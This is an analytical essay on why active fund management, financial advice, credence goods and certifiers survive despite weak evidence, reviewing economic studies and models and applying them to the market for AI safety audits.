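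Clients also seemed to care whether the advice worked. In a 2011 survey, sponsors named choosing managers as one of the two areas in which consultants added the most value. The claims that Cookson and colleagues examined would have made the service look like a bargain. Consultants charged between 0.02% and 0.09% of assets a year for all their advice, and a sponsor with $1 billion paid around $200,000. If the recommendations had added the claimed 1.73%, they would have earned that sponsor more than $17 million. A trustee who believed anything close to that would have had good reason to pay for the advice, even without a hidden motive.

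The blame argument is also a better explanation for hiring consultants than for hiring active managers. Trustees who choose an index fund are well protected too, since nobody can accuse them of picking a bad manager. Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that consultants may favour active funds because these create more work for consultants, but they did not test this.

The strict form of the argument requires trustees to know that the advice adds nothing. Jenkinson and colleagues doubt that they know this, because consultants disclose too little for anyone to find out. A weaker form seems more plausible. Trustees may think the advice helps, but they have little reason to insist on seeing the full record, because the advice protects them whether or not it does. They may also value the reassurance itself, as patients do with a trusted doctor.

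An AI company's board could easily end up in the same position as these managers' clients. Hiring any auditor is enough to meet the White House accord's December deadline, and a legal presumption like the one California dropped from SB 813 would give the board even less reason to ask how good the audit was.

### Advisers who held the same funds

Households face a more obvious problem because their adviser may earn more by selling them an expensive fund. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested advisers by sending them trained undercover clients with different portfolios. Some clients were chasing returns by moving into whatever had recently done well, which benefits an adviser who profits from changes to a portfolio. Others held shares in their employer or a diversified set of very cheap index funds, neither of which earns an adviser much.

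The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that were good for business. They encouraged clients who were chasing returns, and they pushed active funds with higher fees on clients whose cheap, diversified portfolios did not need them. This probably did not help the clients, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether the advisers knew that. An adviser who sincerely believes in active funds might give the same advice as one who only wants the income.

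*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) used records of a large group of Canadian advisers and their clients to test whether advisers gave poor advice out of self-interest or because they believed in it. The advisers typically invested their own money as they told their clients to. They traded often, chased returns and chose expensive active funds over cheap index funds, at a cost to themselves.

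The advisers kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, when they could no longer have been holding such funds just to tell clients "I own this myself". This is much better evidence of sincere belief than anything they could have said in an interview. It suggests that many clients got bad advice from people who were making the same mistake with their own money.

Incentives can lead to bad advice even when advisers are sincere. Someone who thinks index funds are best for nearly everyone may not want a job selling active funds, or may not last long in one. The industry could therefore fill up with people who believe in active funds, without anyone deciding to deceive a client. Disclosing the adviser's commission would do little about this, because an honest but mistaken adviser isn't hiding anything else. The same could happen in AI assurance if people who doubt the value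 of red teaming rarely become professional red teamers.

### Managers on their own work

For *Active fund managers and the rise of Passive investing* (2023), Millo, Spence and Valentine interviewed 69 investment professionals in London, Chicago and New York between April 2019 and May 2021. About half worked for investment funds, and most of the others worked for banks and research firms that advise those funds. Most of the interviews lasted 60 to 75 minutes.

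Many interviewees knew the evidence and accepted it. One fund professional explained that most managers don't beat the index and that passive funds charge less for equal or slightly better results. An analyst who advised active managers said "All my own money is in index funds" and, when asked why he still went to work, said the job was incredibly interesting. Another interviewee admitted having to believe in active management "because of the living that I have".

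Yet fewer than five of the 69 said that they or their firms were trying to adapt through training or new investment methods. Some argued that active management would still be needed because meeting people and judging events takes a human, or because only active managers can press companies to behave better on issues such as climate change. Others said that somebody has to work out what shares are worth. That is partly true, but accurate prices benefit everyone in the market, including index investors who don't pay the manager's fee.

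Several were looking forward to a crash that would show what active managers could do. Millo and colleagues respond that almost half of active UK share funds trailed a common benchmark in the first six months of 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. This is a weak rebuttal, since it implies more than half did not. Powell's *The church of active fund management* cites stronger evidence from Pástor and Vorsatz, who found that almost three quarters of active US share funds trailed the S&P 500 during the ten worst weeks of the crash.

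Powell's article is mainly about a second set of interviews, which Spence published in 2026 as *Trading in the end times*. Spence spoke to 28 senior fund managers in Australia and New Zealand, and some were even more candid. One said that the average fund underperforms the index and "charges a fee for the pleasure of it". Another estimated that at least half of many active managers' portfolios is passive or nearly so. Spence compares the industry to a religious community that keeps its faith when prophecies fail. Powell writes for a publisher that provides marketing for advisers who favour low-cost investing, and he probably chose the most damaging quotations.

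Interviews like these can show that some sellers keep selling their product after reading the evidence against it, so simple ignorance doesn't explain their behavior. It is unclear how common this is, because neither group was a random sample of the industry. Millo and colleagues spoke mostly to people who pick shares by studying individual companies, and only to a few who use statistical methods. It is also hard to know how far to trust people's accounts of their own motives, especially when their income is at stake. The analyst with his savings in index funds is more convincing than most, though even he only described his investments and didn't produce an account statement.

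### Clients who stay and clients who switch

The managers Spence interviewed also talked about which clients were easiest to keep. One called household savings "very sticky money" that leaves only after a fund has done badly for a very long time. Another, who ran A$3.5 billion for households and A$15 billion for institutions, said the household side was less than a third of the firm but produced two thirds of the profit. If those sums cover the whole firm, each household dollar earned it about eight times as much profit as each institutional dollar. The higher cost of serving many small accounts could justify higher fees but not higher profits.

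Pension funds regularly fired their managers, so reluctance to leave does not explain why they stayed with active management. They usually hired another active manager as a replacement, which meant the industry could keep a client that one manager had lost through poor results. AI developers might likewise replace an auditor after an embarrassing failure and order the same kind of audit from a competitor.

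Among the causes these studies support, selective reporting has the firmest evidence, because Cookson and colleagues could check the claims against the underlying data. Standard rules for reporting performance would remove much of it. The evidence for sincere error is also strong, at least among Canadian advisers, but better records will help only if advisers are willing to believe them. Households that rarely leave may never look at the records, so someone else would have to act for them. Blame protection has less direct evidence but may be the hardest cause to remove, because even useless advice protects trustees as long as pension members and courts think a careful trustee would have followed it.

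## What moved money out of active funds

Clients left active funds in large numbers, but it took decades, and nearly half the money is still there. At the end of June 2026, index funds held 53.7% of the assets in US long-term funds (those that invest in shares, bonds or a mix), according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026). They held 63.8% of the assets in funds that invest in US shares. The academic evidence against active funds was nearly sixty years old by then, so something else must have helped determine when people moved. Cheaper products, new rules on advisers' pay, fee disclosure and lawsuits all came within a few decades of each other, so it is hard to separate their effects.

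### Fifty years of index funds

Jensen published his study of 115 funds in 1968, but savers who believed it had no index fund to buy until Vanguard opened the first one to the public in August 1976. Rekenthaler recalls in *Index Funds Have Officially Won* that fund investors barely noticed index funds even twenty years later. When Rekenthaler, a researcher at Morningstar, suggested in the mid-1990s that index funds might one day hold 30% of the industry's assets, people thought the prediction brash. Institutions had adopted indexing sooner, though many pension funds kept hiring active managers.

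S&P began its regular scorecards in 2002. From 2006 onwards, investors took more money out of active US share funds each year than they put in, according to the Investment Company Institute's *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026). Index funds overtook active funds at the end of 2023, with about $13.3 trillion compared with just over $13.2 trillion, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Passive eclipses active in US fund market as assets swell to $13.3tn*.

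Fees fell over the same period. The figures below combine the institute's asset data with the average fees in the Investment Company Institute's *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026), which give more weight to larger funds.

| End of year | Index funds' share of US long-term fund assets | Money in active funds | Yearly fee, active share funds | Yearly fee, index share funds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
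| 2010 | 19% | $8.0 trillion | 0.96% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | 40% | $14.9 trillion | 0.71% | 0.06% |
| 2025 | 52% | $17.6 trillion | 0.64% | 0.05% |

Active funds lost market share, but the money in them more than doubled, largely because markets rose. Their average fee fell by about a third, so the industry's yearly income from active funds probably grew by roughly 45% between 2010 and 2025, about enough to keep up with inflation. This estimate is crude because it assumes that fees on all active funds fell as fast as fees on active share funds. Half a century of competition from index funds has so far slowed growth for active managers as a group but has not caused a collapse.

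The fall in fees also looks bigger than it was. Some of it came from investors moving to cheaper active funds. Some came from a change in billing that saved clients nothing, because many now pay separately for an adviser whose pay used to be included in the fund's fee.

### Why a cheap substitute was not enough

Clients had both the evidence and a cheap alternative by 1976, but they didn't start moving their money until later. One likely reason for the delay is that most people bought their funds through brokers and advisers. Even in 2025, 68% of US households that owned mutual funds outside workplace retirement plans held some through an investment professional. Funds traditionally paid these sellers through a sales charge or a yearly commission, and an index fund that charges almost nothing has little money to pay them.

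Sun (2021), in *Index Fund Entry and Financial Product Market Competition*, tested how active funds' response to cheap index funds depended on who sold them. Vanguard introduced its index funds in different parts of the market at different times, so Sun could compare how existing active funds responded as each one arrived. Funds sold directly to investors cut their fees by 5% of the average fee, while funds sold through brokers raised theirs by 6%. Sun attributes the increase to price-conscious clients leaving the broker-sold funds, since the clients who remained were less likely to object to a higher price.

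These changes are small, about five or six hundredths of a percentage point on a fee of 1% a year. But they went in opposite directions in response to the same competitor, which is good evidence that a cheap substitute mostly helps people who choose for themselves. The new index funds also slowed the growth of active funds, so they took business even where they didn't force fees down.

The way American advisers are paid has since changed a great deal. Funds with neither a sales charge nor a yearly distribution fee made up 46% of long-term mutual fund sales in 2000 and 92% in 2025. An adviser who charges a percentage of the client's portfolio earns the same from an index fund as from an active one, and may find a client with index funds easier to keep. Indexing didn't ruin advisers, because clients still wanted help with taxes, goals and how much risk to take. Rekenthaler remembers dozens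 of advisers worrying that it would.

The change in how advisers were paid probably helped cause the move to index funds, but demand for cheap funds may also have led advisers to change how they charged. Retirement plans and people who invest without an adviser also account for some of the growth in commission-free sales.

AI assurance doesn't yet have an equivalent of the index fund. The closest thing might be a cheap, automated set of standard tests. Buyers could then ask what an expensive audit found that the standard tests missed.

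### What happened when governments changed advisers' pay

The change in Britain was more abrupt. At the end of 2012, a package of rules called the Retail Distribution Review banned advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investment products they recommended. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) includes an evaluation by the consultancy Europe Economics, which found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell and sales of those that had paid little or none rose. The shift happened too suddenly around the date of the ban to be fully explained by other trends, such as the growth of online fund shops.

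Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. But advice became more expensive, and Europe Economics could not tell whether clients paid less in total. Later estimates suggest a modest saving. Fedorova's *Retail investment fees in UK remain above 2.5% a year* reports research by the accountants Grant Thornton, which found that the full cost of advice and products from a single mass-market firm fell from 2.86% a year in December 2012 to 2.56%.

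The ban reached online fund shops, known as platforms, in April 2014. *Best buys and own brands* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2019) used the regulator's confidential data on three large platforms from 2006 to 2015. Before the ban, funds typically paid the platform 0.5% to 0.75% of a client's investment each year, and few clients knew about it. Funds that paid more were more likely to appear on the platforms' lists of recommended funds. Morningstar's analysts, who received no such payments, showed no preference for the same funds, so hidden quality is unlikely to explain the pattern.

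After the ban, yearly costs fell by 0.26 percentage points for funds that the platforms offered both before and after it. The fall was 0.33 points when funds that platforms dropped or added at the time are included. The platforms' recommendations also began to contain useful information beyond Morningstar's ratings. But platforms became more likely to recommend funds run by their own companies. The cost figures compare the periods before and after the ban without a control group of unaffected platforms, so part of the fall may have other causes.

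Israel's reform allows a better comparison, and its result counts against the idea that lower commissions drive money into index funds. In May 2013 the government cut the yearly commission on active share funds from 0.8% to 0.35%. It cut commissions on other active funds by 0.05 percentage points or less, and index funds had never paid any. In *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice*, Sokolinski (2023) therefore compared active share funds with funds whose commissions had changed little or not at all. The two groups had followed similar trends before the reform.

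Active share funds passed on the whole cut to investors. They then grew 2.4 percentage points a month faster than the comparison funds, and over two years their market share rose by around 40%. Most of the new money seems to have come from outside the mutual fund industry, perhaps from bank accounts or directly held shares. Funds with price-sensitive investors gained the most, which suggests that people were responding to the lower price.

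Israeli banks sell about 97% of fund shares and may not pay their advisers according to sales, so the result may not carry over to countries where advisers gain more from a sale. It still shows that a rule can make a market fairer and cheaper while helping the product reformers expected it to hurt. Sokolinski also cites a study that found India's 2009 ban on upfront sales charges had no effect on the flow of money into funds.

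Even in Britain, the commission ban does not fully explain the growth of index funds. At a round table published by Funds Europe, Martyn Gilbey of Aberdeen Asset Management also mentioned workplace pensions, whose standard funds must stay within a price cap. The cap favours index funds whether or not the people choosing funds have read the research on active managers.

### Disclosure, lawsuits and the 2017 market study

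Scorecards require standard rules for reporting returns and fees, but clients don't necessarily use the published numbers. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Asset Management Market Study Final Report* (2017) found that a significant number of British households did not know they were paying fund charges. This was more than four years after the advice reforms, which included new disclosure rules.

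Clients can respond to information that is easy to see. Cookson and colleagues found that investors put less money into a recommended fund when it obviously belonged to the platform's own company, but did not adjust for hidden commissions. Knowing who paid whom may therefore help clients more than a long table of charges.

US employers also risked being sued for offering expensive funds in their retirement plans. Workers were already filing such suits by 2012, when federal rules began to require that employers and workers receive standard information about plan fees. In *Tibble v. Edison International*, employees complained that their plan had bought costly versions of funds when it could have had nearly identical ones for less. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled in that case that employers have a continuing duty to monitor a plan's investments.

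Lawsuits like this change what a cautious employer should do. Trustees can protect themselves from blame by following a respected consultant, but once courts ask about fees, keeping an expensive fund without a good reason becomes a risk. I expect the fear of blame that once led trustees to choose familiar managers to lead them to choose cheap funds instead. The size of the effect is uncertain because the disclosure rules covered most plans at about the same time, and index funds were already growing before the rules took effect.

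The British regulator's 2017 study found average profit margins of 36% among the firms it sampled, and little sign that managers cut prices to win clients. Charges on active funds had been broadly stable for ten years. Product prices did fall after the commission ban, but probably because the ban removed the seller's share of the fee while leaving the manager's share much as it was. The study also found no clear link between a fund's charges and its returns before fees, and some evidence that expensive funds did worse after fees.

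The Financial Conduct Authority's *Asset management market study* sets out the rules that followed. Fund companies had to assess whether each fund offered value and make at least a quarter of their board members independent. The rules also made it easier for them to move clients to cheaper versions of the same fund. FF News' *FCA Finds Fund Managers' Value Assessments Significantly Improved* later reported that the assessments had led to fee changes that saved consumers "millions of pounds". That is not much in an industry that managed over £1 trillion for British households, since even £100 million a year would be 0.01% of that sum.

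Evidence about performance probably affected where clients moved their money. Index funds hold 63.8% of the assets in US share funds but only 38.2% in bond funds, where active managers have a much better record. In June 2026 investors withdrew a net $24 billion from active US share funds and put $36 billion into active bond funds. Large US companies are also among the cheapest investments to index, so cost may explain some of this difference. But given the long delay after 1968 and the different outcomes for directly sold and broker-sold funds, evidence probably wouldn't have moved so much money without a cheap product and sellers who could afford to recommend it.

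The research may have had its greatest influence on the people who built the index fund. Hargreaves Lansdown notes that Vanguard started its fund because it believed that picking shares does not pay off in the long run. By the mid-1990s the fund had an attractive twenty-year record, so even clients who chased past returns had a reason to buy it.

### What survived

Traditional active funds worldwide still held $27 trillion at the end of 2024, more than all exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and traditional index funds combined, according to Morningstar's *Worldwide Fund Flow Report 2024 in Review*. ETFs are funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange, and most of them track an index.

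Active managers have also started to use the cheaper ETF format. Active ETFs held a record $1.82 trillion worldwide in October 2025, after 67 consecutive months of net inflows, according to Money Management's *Actively managed ETF global market hits record high*. In the US, the average active stock ETF charged 0.44% in 2025, compared with 0.64% for the average active stock mutual fund. So some of the active management that survived charges investors less than what it replaced. The clients who remain also choose fairly well. InvestmentNews reports that in 16 of 20 categories, the average dollar in active funds did better over ten years than the average active fund.

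Funds that critics call closet trackers charge active fees while holding nearly the same shares as the index, which makes them harder to defend. The Financial Conduct Authority estimated that about £109 billion was in supposedly active funds that closely mirrored the market and cost much more than index funds. Bamford's *Why high priced closet trackers rip off investors* cites the European markets regulator's estimate that a sixth of active funds sold in Europe might be closet trackers.

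Active funds that mostly track the index are poor value. Suppose a fund keeps 80% of its money in the index, lets its manager invest the other 20%, and charges 0.64% a year, while an index fund charges 0.05%. The client could buy the index part for 0.04% of the total, so the remaining 0.60% pays for the manager's work on a fifth of the money. The manager must beat the market by 3% a year on that fifth just to cover the cost.

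*The Rise of Passive Investing and Active Mutual Fund Skill* (Huang, 2024) offers a more charitable explanation for some of these funds. A skilled manager with a few good ideas may keep the rest of the portfolio close to the index so that bad luck there doesn't hide the gains from those ideas. Huang found that active funds took less risk relative to their benchmarks as index investing grew. Sun, however, found that existing managers became more active in response to Vanguard's new funds, so how managers respond to this competition remains unsettled.

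Huang's main finding is that weak active funds close sooner when they face more competition from index funds. Among US stock funds from 2004 to 2020, when index funds' share of a fund category rose by one standard deviation, an underperforming active fund's risk of closing rose by 14% to 24%. Huang reasons that when less active money chases the same opportunities, a good manager should find it easier to beat the market, so a bad result becomes a clearer sign of low skill.

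If skilled managers match the market on average and unskilled ones trail it by 30 points, a fund that trails by 6 points looks more like the skilled group. If index investing then grows until skilled managers beat the market by 15 points and unskilled ones trail it by 15, the same fund looks more like the unskilled group, and clients leave. These figures are exaggerated for illustration, but the fund closures are real. A second test, designed to rule out changing fashions in investment as the explanation, gave similar results.

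Closing weak funds should raise the average quality of those left, though some of the closed funds were surely just unlucky. But success is still uncommon among active funds. Of those that invested in fast-growing large US companies twenty years ago, two thirds have since closed, and fewer than 1% survived and beat competing index funds.

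## Economic models of how an unproven service survives competition

Competition can be slow to remove a service that does not deliver what it promises. Index funds, for example, took almost fifty years to win half of the money in US long-term funds. Economists and sociologists have proposed several explanations for why such services survive, some about funds and others about car repairs, certificates or credit ratings. The right remedy for AI assurance depends on which explanation is correct. Better evidence about auditors would change the market if buyers overestimate what they are getting, but it might change very little if they have other reasons to pay.

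### Trust in a particular manager

*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) assumes that many people are too nervous to take financial risks alone. They hire a manager much as patients go to a familiar doctor, even for routine advice. Their trust comes from personal contact, advertising and friends, and in the basic model this trust doesn't depend on the manager's results.

Each client divides their savings between a safe asset and a risky one, which is expected to earn R more than the safe asset and has variance σ. The client's satisfaction with their final wealth c is

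E(c) − (a/2)Var(c)

where a is the client's anxiety about risk. Without a manager, a is infinite and the client leaves everything in the bank. This applies even to index funds, which these clients won't buy without help. There are two managers, A and B, and half of the clients trust each one more. With the less trusted manager, a client's anxiety rises from a to a/τ, and τ is spread evenly across clients between 1 − θ and 1. So θ is the dispersion of trust. At θ = 0 clients trust both managers equally, and at θ = 1 some would hardly consider using the other one.

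The fee follows in four steps:

1. A client who pays a fee of f puts (R − f)/(aσ) into the risky asset, so a higher fee means a smaller investment.
2. The client's gain compared with the bank is then (R − f)²/(2aσ). If A charges more than B, clients who prefer A stay only if their τ is no more than (R − f<sub>A</sub>)²/(R − f<sub>B</sub>)².
3. A's profit is the fee times the investment per client times the number who stay. It is proportional to f<sub>A</sub> × (R − f<sub>A</sub>) × [(R − f<sub>A</sub>)²/(R − f<sub>B</sub>)² − (1 − θ)].
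4. At the most profitable fee, a small increase earns A as much from the clients who stay as it loses through smaller investments and departures. When both managers charge the same f, this means that 1/f = 1/(R − f) + 2/[θ(R − f)].

Solving for f gives

f = θR / [2(1 + θ)]

If the risky asset earns 6% more than the safe one, the results are:

| Dispersion of trust (θ) | Fee | Client's return above the safe asset |
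| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 4.5% |

The model leaves out the managers' own costs, so a 0% fee means a fee that just covers costs. Neither manager gains by undercutting the other. At θ = 0.5, for example, a manager who cut the fee from 1% to 0.5% would attract about 45% more money but earn 28% less profit.

Neither manager has any skill at picking investments, so clients have a negative alpha equal to the fee. They are still better off than with all their money in the bank. Suppose the risky asset has a standard deviation of 20% and a is 2. At a fee of 1%, the client puts 62.5% of their savings into it and expects their total savings to earn about 3.1 percentage points a year more than in the bank. After allowing for the anxiety, this is worth as much to the client as a guaranteed gain of about 1.6 points over the bank rate. An index fund would return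 more, but the client would not have bought one without a manager.

That last assumption is strong, and millions of people buy index funds without advice. Gennaioli and colleagues argue that their results only require clients to take more risk with a manager than without one, and some evidence suggests that they do. The paper cites Chalmers and Reuter, who looked at investors whose age, income and similar traits made them likely to use an adviser. Those who used one held portfolios with a β 0.4 higher than those who didn't. *Trust and Delegated Investing*, by Weber, Germann and Loos, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants took substantially more risk with a more trustworthy manager, even if that manager charged more. Evidence that advised clients took no more risk than similar people without advisers, or that fees were no higher on assets with higher expected returns, would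 undermine the model.

Clients do less well if they have mistaken beliefs, because the fee then depends on the return they expect rather than the true one. At θ = 0.5, managers can charge 1.5% for a fashionable asset that clients expect to earn 9%, even if it will really earn 3% and would otherwise support a fee of only 0.5%. They therefore have little reason to correct the mistake, which fits the behaviour of the advisers that Mullainathan and colleagues tested with undercover clients. (Shleifer and Vishny co-founded an investment firm, in which Vishny still had a stake when the paper came out.)

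An audit could reassure an AI developer's board in the same way and make it more willing to release a model. But fund clients bear the extra risk themselves and expect a reward for it, whereas much of the risk from an AI model falls on other people. So the conclusion that trust leaves everyone better off doesn't apply to AI audits.

### Skill that clients compete away

Berk and van Binsbergen's defence of fund managers builds on an earlier model by Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*. In this model managers differ in ability, but nobody knows how good each one is, including the manager. Everyone learns from the fund's returns. Big funds are harder to run well because large trades move prices and good ideas run out. Clients send money to any fund they expect to beat its benchmark and withdraw it from any fund they expect to trail. The money stops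 moving when

expected return above the benchmark before costs = running cost per dollar + fee

Suppose a fund manager can beat the benchmark by 4% before costs and charges a 1% fee, and each $100 million in the fund adds one percentage point to its running cost. Clients will invest until the fund reaches $300 million, when the 3% running cost and the 1% fee cancel the gain. If a good year persuades clients that the manager can beat the benchmark by 5% before costs, the fund grows to $400 million. The manager's income rises from $3 million to $4 million, but clients still expect to do no better than the benchmark.

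This explains why investors put money into funds with high past returns even though those returns don't last. Berk and Green chose values for managers' ability that roughly matched how long real funds survived and how much new money followed good results. With these values, about 80% of managers could earn more than their 1.5% fee on the first dollar they invested. Fama and French's seemingly very different estimates are for what managers achieved with funds at their actual size. A more serious worry is that Berk and Green inferred the 80% from clients' behaviour by assuming that clients judge managers rationally. If clients were mostly chasing luck, the same data would make managers look more skilled than they are.

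Fama and French reject the model's main prediction, that clients' net alpha is zero. They found that active funds as a whole had a negative net alpha, and that too many funds had very bad records. The fund at the 10th percentile had a t-statistic of −2.34, compared with an average of −1.32 in simulations where every manager could cover costs. If clients behaved as Berk and Green assume, they would have withdrawn their money from the weakest funds. Fama and French also object that investors in the model together beat the market before costs, which Sharpe's arithmetic shows is impossible for all investors combined.

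Berk and van Binsbergen answer the first objection with their comparison against Vanguard's index funds, which showed no shortfall for clients. On the arithmetic, professionals may win at the expense of amateurs, whom the model leaves out. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimate in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* that 75% of funds had a true net alpha of zero, which also offers some support. But they found almost no funds with a positive net alpha by 2006.

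The reply explains the average fund better than the worst ones, which kept clients who should have left. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth (2025) also argues that the model incorrectly handles changes in fund size caused by investment returns, and proposes an alternative. The model is probably still right about its basic point, that clients can get nothing extra from a skilled seller if they all compete for that seller's limited time or ideas. It has little to do with AI auditors yet, because their clients have no published results to learn from.

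### Services whose quality buyers cannot judge

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A driver whose car works after an expensive repair doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have been enough. Darby and Karni took prices as given and found that sellers would exploit the buyer's ignorance. A garage with spare capacity has a reason to do unnecessary work, while a busy one would rather charge for work it hasn't done.

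Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, show that honest service can nevertheless survive if sellers set their own prices. It does so under these conditions:

- Clients are alike in how likely they are to need the expensive repair and in how much they value a working car.
- Getting a second diagnosis costs so much that clients stay with the first expert.
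- Clients can verify which repair they received, or the law makes experts liable for doing too little. Only one of these is necessary.

Suppose a cheap repair costs a garage 100, an expensive one costs it 400, and one car in four needs the expensive repair. If the garage charges 150 and 450, it earns 50 either way and has no reason to lie. If it charges 150 and 500, it earns more from the expensive repair and will recommend it to everyone. Clients can work this out from the price list and expect an average of 225 in wasted work per car, so a rival that earns the same profit on both repairs can win them over and still make money.

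That result requires that clients be able to verify the repair. If they can't, liability still prevents inadequate repairs, and the garage won't do unnecessary work because it can bill for the expensive repair without carrying it out. Clients may overpay, but their cars get the right repair. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, found that liability made a large difference and verifiability made little or no difference.

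The theory predicts that clients who know what they need will get better service than those who don't when these safeguards are missing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This roughly fits the prediction, though doctors' families may differ from other people in other ways.

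An AI developer may never learn that an auditor missed a dangerous flaw, whereas a driver finds out that a repair was too small because the car still doesn't work. Liability has little effect when nobody discovers the failure. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also leave aside cases where clients can't see how much effort went into the diagnosis, and an audit is mostly diagnosis. Detailed test records would help, as would a fee that doesn't depend on what the auditor finds. An auditor that also sells repairs for the flaws it finds would have the same temptation as the garage with unequal margins.

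### Certifiers who reveal very little

Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) studies a certifier with no competitors that can discover a product's quality and decides how much to tell buyers. The certifier earns the most by revealing only whether the product meets a minimum standard, and it can still take a large share of the profits.

*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz 2026) describes an extreme case in which the certificate contains no information. For a simple example of the same effect, suppose that AI developers' systems are worth between $0 and $1 million to a buyer, with values spread evenly. Each developer knows what its own system is worth but buyers don't, so every system sells for the average of $500,000. A certifier then offers a certificate for $500,000 without doing any tests. If buyers assume that only worthless systems lack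 one, every developer except the worst will pay. Certified systems still sell for $500,000, all of which goes to the certifier.

Nobody in this example is mistaken. Buyers know that the certificate is uninformative and pay the correct average price, and developers know they are paying to avoid suspicion. But the certificate sells only if buyers think uncertified systems are worse than average. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2022) studies a certifier that can't count on buyers believing this. Such a certifier would use a noisy test with many possible scores, even though an accurate test was available.

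Lizzeri's certifier is also more useful when sellers can improve their products. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that the certifier then leads sellers to raise quality, though not as much as they would if buyers were fully informed.

Celik and Strausz add a problem that seems especially relevant to AI, where a developer may not know whether its own model is safe. In their model, a certifier offers a menu of certificates, and each seller's choice reveals what that seller already believes. The certifier willingly reveals all of this but limits tests that would produce new information, even when they cost nothing to run. Confident sellers gain most from a rigorous test because they will probably pass. If the certifier sold such a test cheaply to doubtful sellers, the confident ones would buy the cheap version instead of paying more. Celik and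 Strausz therefore recommend that regulators encourage certifiers to gather new information.

A monopoly certifier that voluntarily published exact scores would be evidence against Lizzeri's model. *Coarse Grades* notes that pass-or-fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep the exact test results confidential. This fits the model, but a more charitable explanation is that a simple pass mark may persuade middling firms to take part when a detailed ranking would have put them off.

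In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn. *Selling Information for Bilateral Trade* (Evans and Park, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that sell information to buyers. This is encouraging, but it assumes that certifiers report honestly under the rules they have announced.

### Clients who shop for a good report

Competition can make things worse if certifiers can lie and clients can choose which reports to publish. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models agencies that rate investments for the companies selling them. An agency shows the company its proposed rating, and the company pays only if it decides to publish the rating. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others understand the agency's incentives.

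The agency's temptation comes down to a comparison. It gains by inflating a rating if

fee > chance of exposure × future profits lost

If a rating agency can earn a $1 million fee by inflating a rating, but has a 10% chance of being exposed and losing $20 million in future profits, inflating costs it $2 million on average, so it stays honest. If the chance of exposure falls to 3%, the expected cost is only $600,000 and inflating the rating is profitable. Bolton and colleagues therefore predict more rating inflation in booms, when fewer investments fail and more investors are trusting. Concern for its reputation is most likely to keep an agency honest when failures are visible, people can trace them to the rating, and the agency has a lot of future business to lose. A rival that takes half of that business also weakens the incentive to be honest.

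Shopping for assessors makes a published pass less reliable even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous AI model by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer hires two and publishes only the more favorable report, its chance of an undeserved pass rises to 36%, and with five it rises to 67%. Investors or customers could allow for this if they knew how many reports the developer had bought, but they usually see only the one it published.

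The model predicts that clients will drop assessors who give them bad news, and that published ratings will be less reliable when clients can hide unfavourable ones. The model would be hard to defend if hidden reports turned out to be about as favourable as published ones. Reputation is weakest as a check on auditors when disasters are rare, because an AI auditor could give careless approvals for years before anyone noticed. Paying auditors up front would remove their immediate reason to please the client, but they would still hope to be hired again.

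### Procedures adopted for legitimacy

Sociologists can explain an unproven service's survival without assuming that anyone is calculating profits. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as signs of a well-run organisation. The resulting legitimacy brings money and protection from criticism, whether or not the procedures improve the work. Because the procedures often interfere with the work, organisations let daily practice differ from them and avoid inspecting the results closely. A hospital, for example, can count the patients it has treated instead of those it has cured.

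*The Audit Society* (Power, 1997) applies similar ideas to the rapid growth of auditing in Britain from the 1980s. Power, an accounting professor, observed that auditors often checked an organisation's systems of control rather than the quality of its work. Organisations responded by producing records that were easy to audit. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people usually demanded more or better audits, and few asked whether auditing worked at all.

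The White House accord could easily follow this pattern. Its external auditors are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, which might mean attacking the model to test them, or confirming that an internal team has filled in its checklists.

Meyer and Rowan's account is harder to test than the economic models because almost any useless procedure seems to fit it. But it does predict that organisations will adopt a procedure soon after a law or respected body endorses it, even if they have little need for it, and that their daily work will change little. If organisations instead adopted audits mainly where audits had proved useful, and dropped methods that failed to find deliberately planted flaws, the account would be wrong for this market.

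### Mistaken buyers and compulsory audits

In the fund models, the person who pays for the service also relies on it. In AI assurance, a developer may pay for an audit it knows is weak, while its customers rely on the audit without knowing this. "Buyers" in the table below therefore includes everyone who acts on the result. The models mostly assume voluntary purchases, so the last column extends their logic to audits required by law.

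| Model | Do buyers have to be mistaken? | Likely effect of compulsory audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | No, although mistaken beliefs make managers' advice worse | Higher fees if developers care who audits them, but a price war if any auditor will do |
| Scarce skill | No | Good auditors charge more or take on too much work, and weak ones find clients more easily |
| Credence goods | No, they can suspect poor service without being able to prove it | Honest audits survive if someone can verify the work or hold auditors liable for what they miss |
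| Monopoly certifier | No | Buying a certificate no longer sends a signal, so its value depends on what the law makes it reveal |
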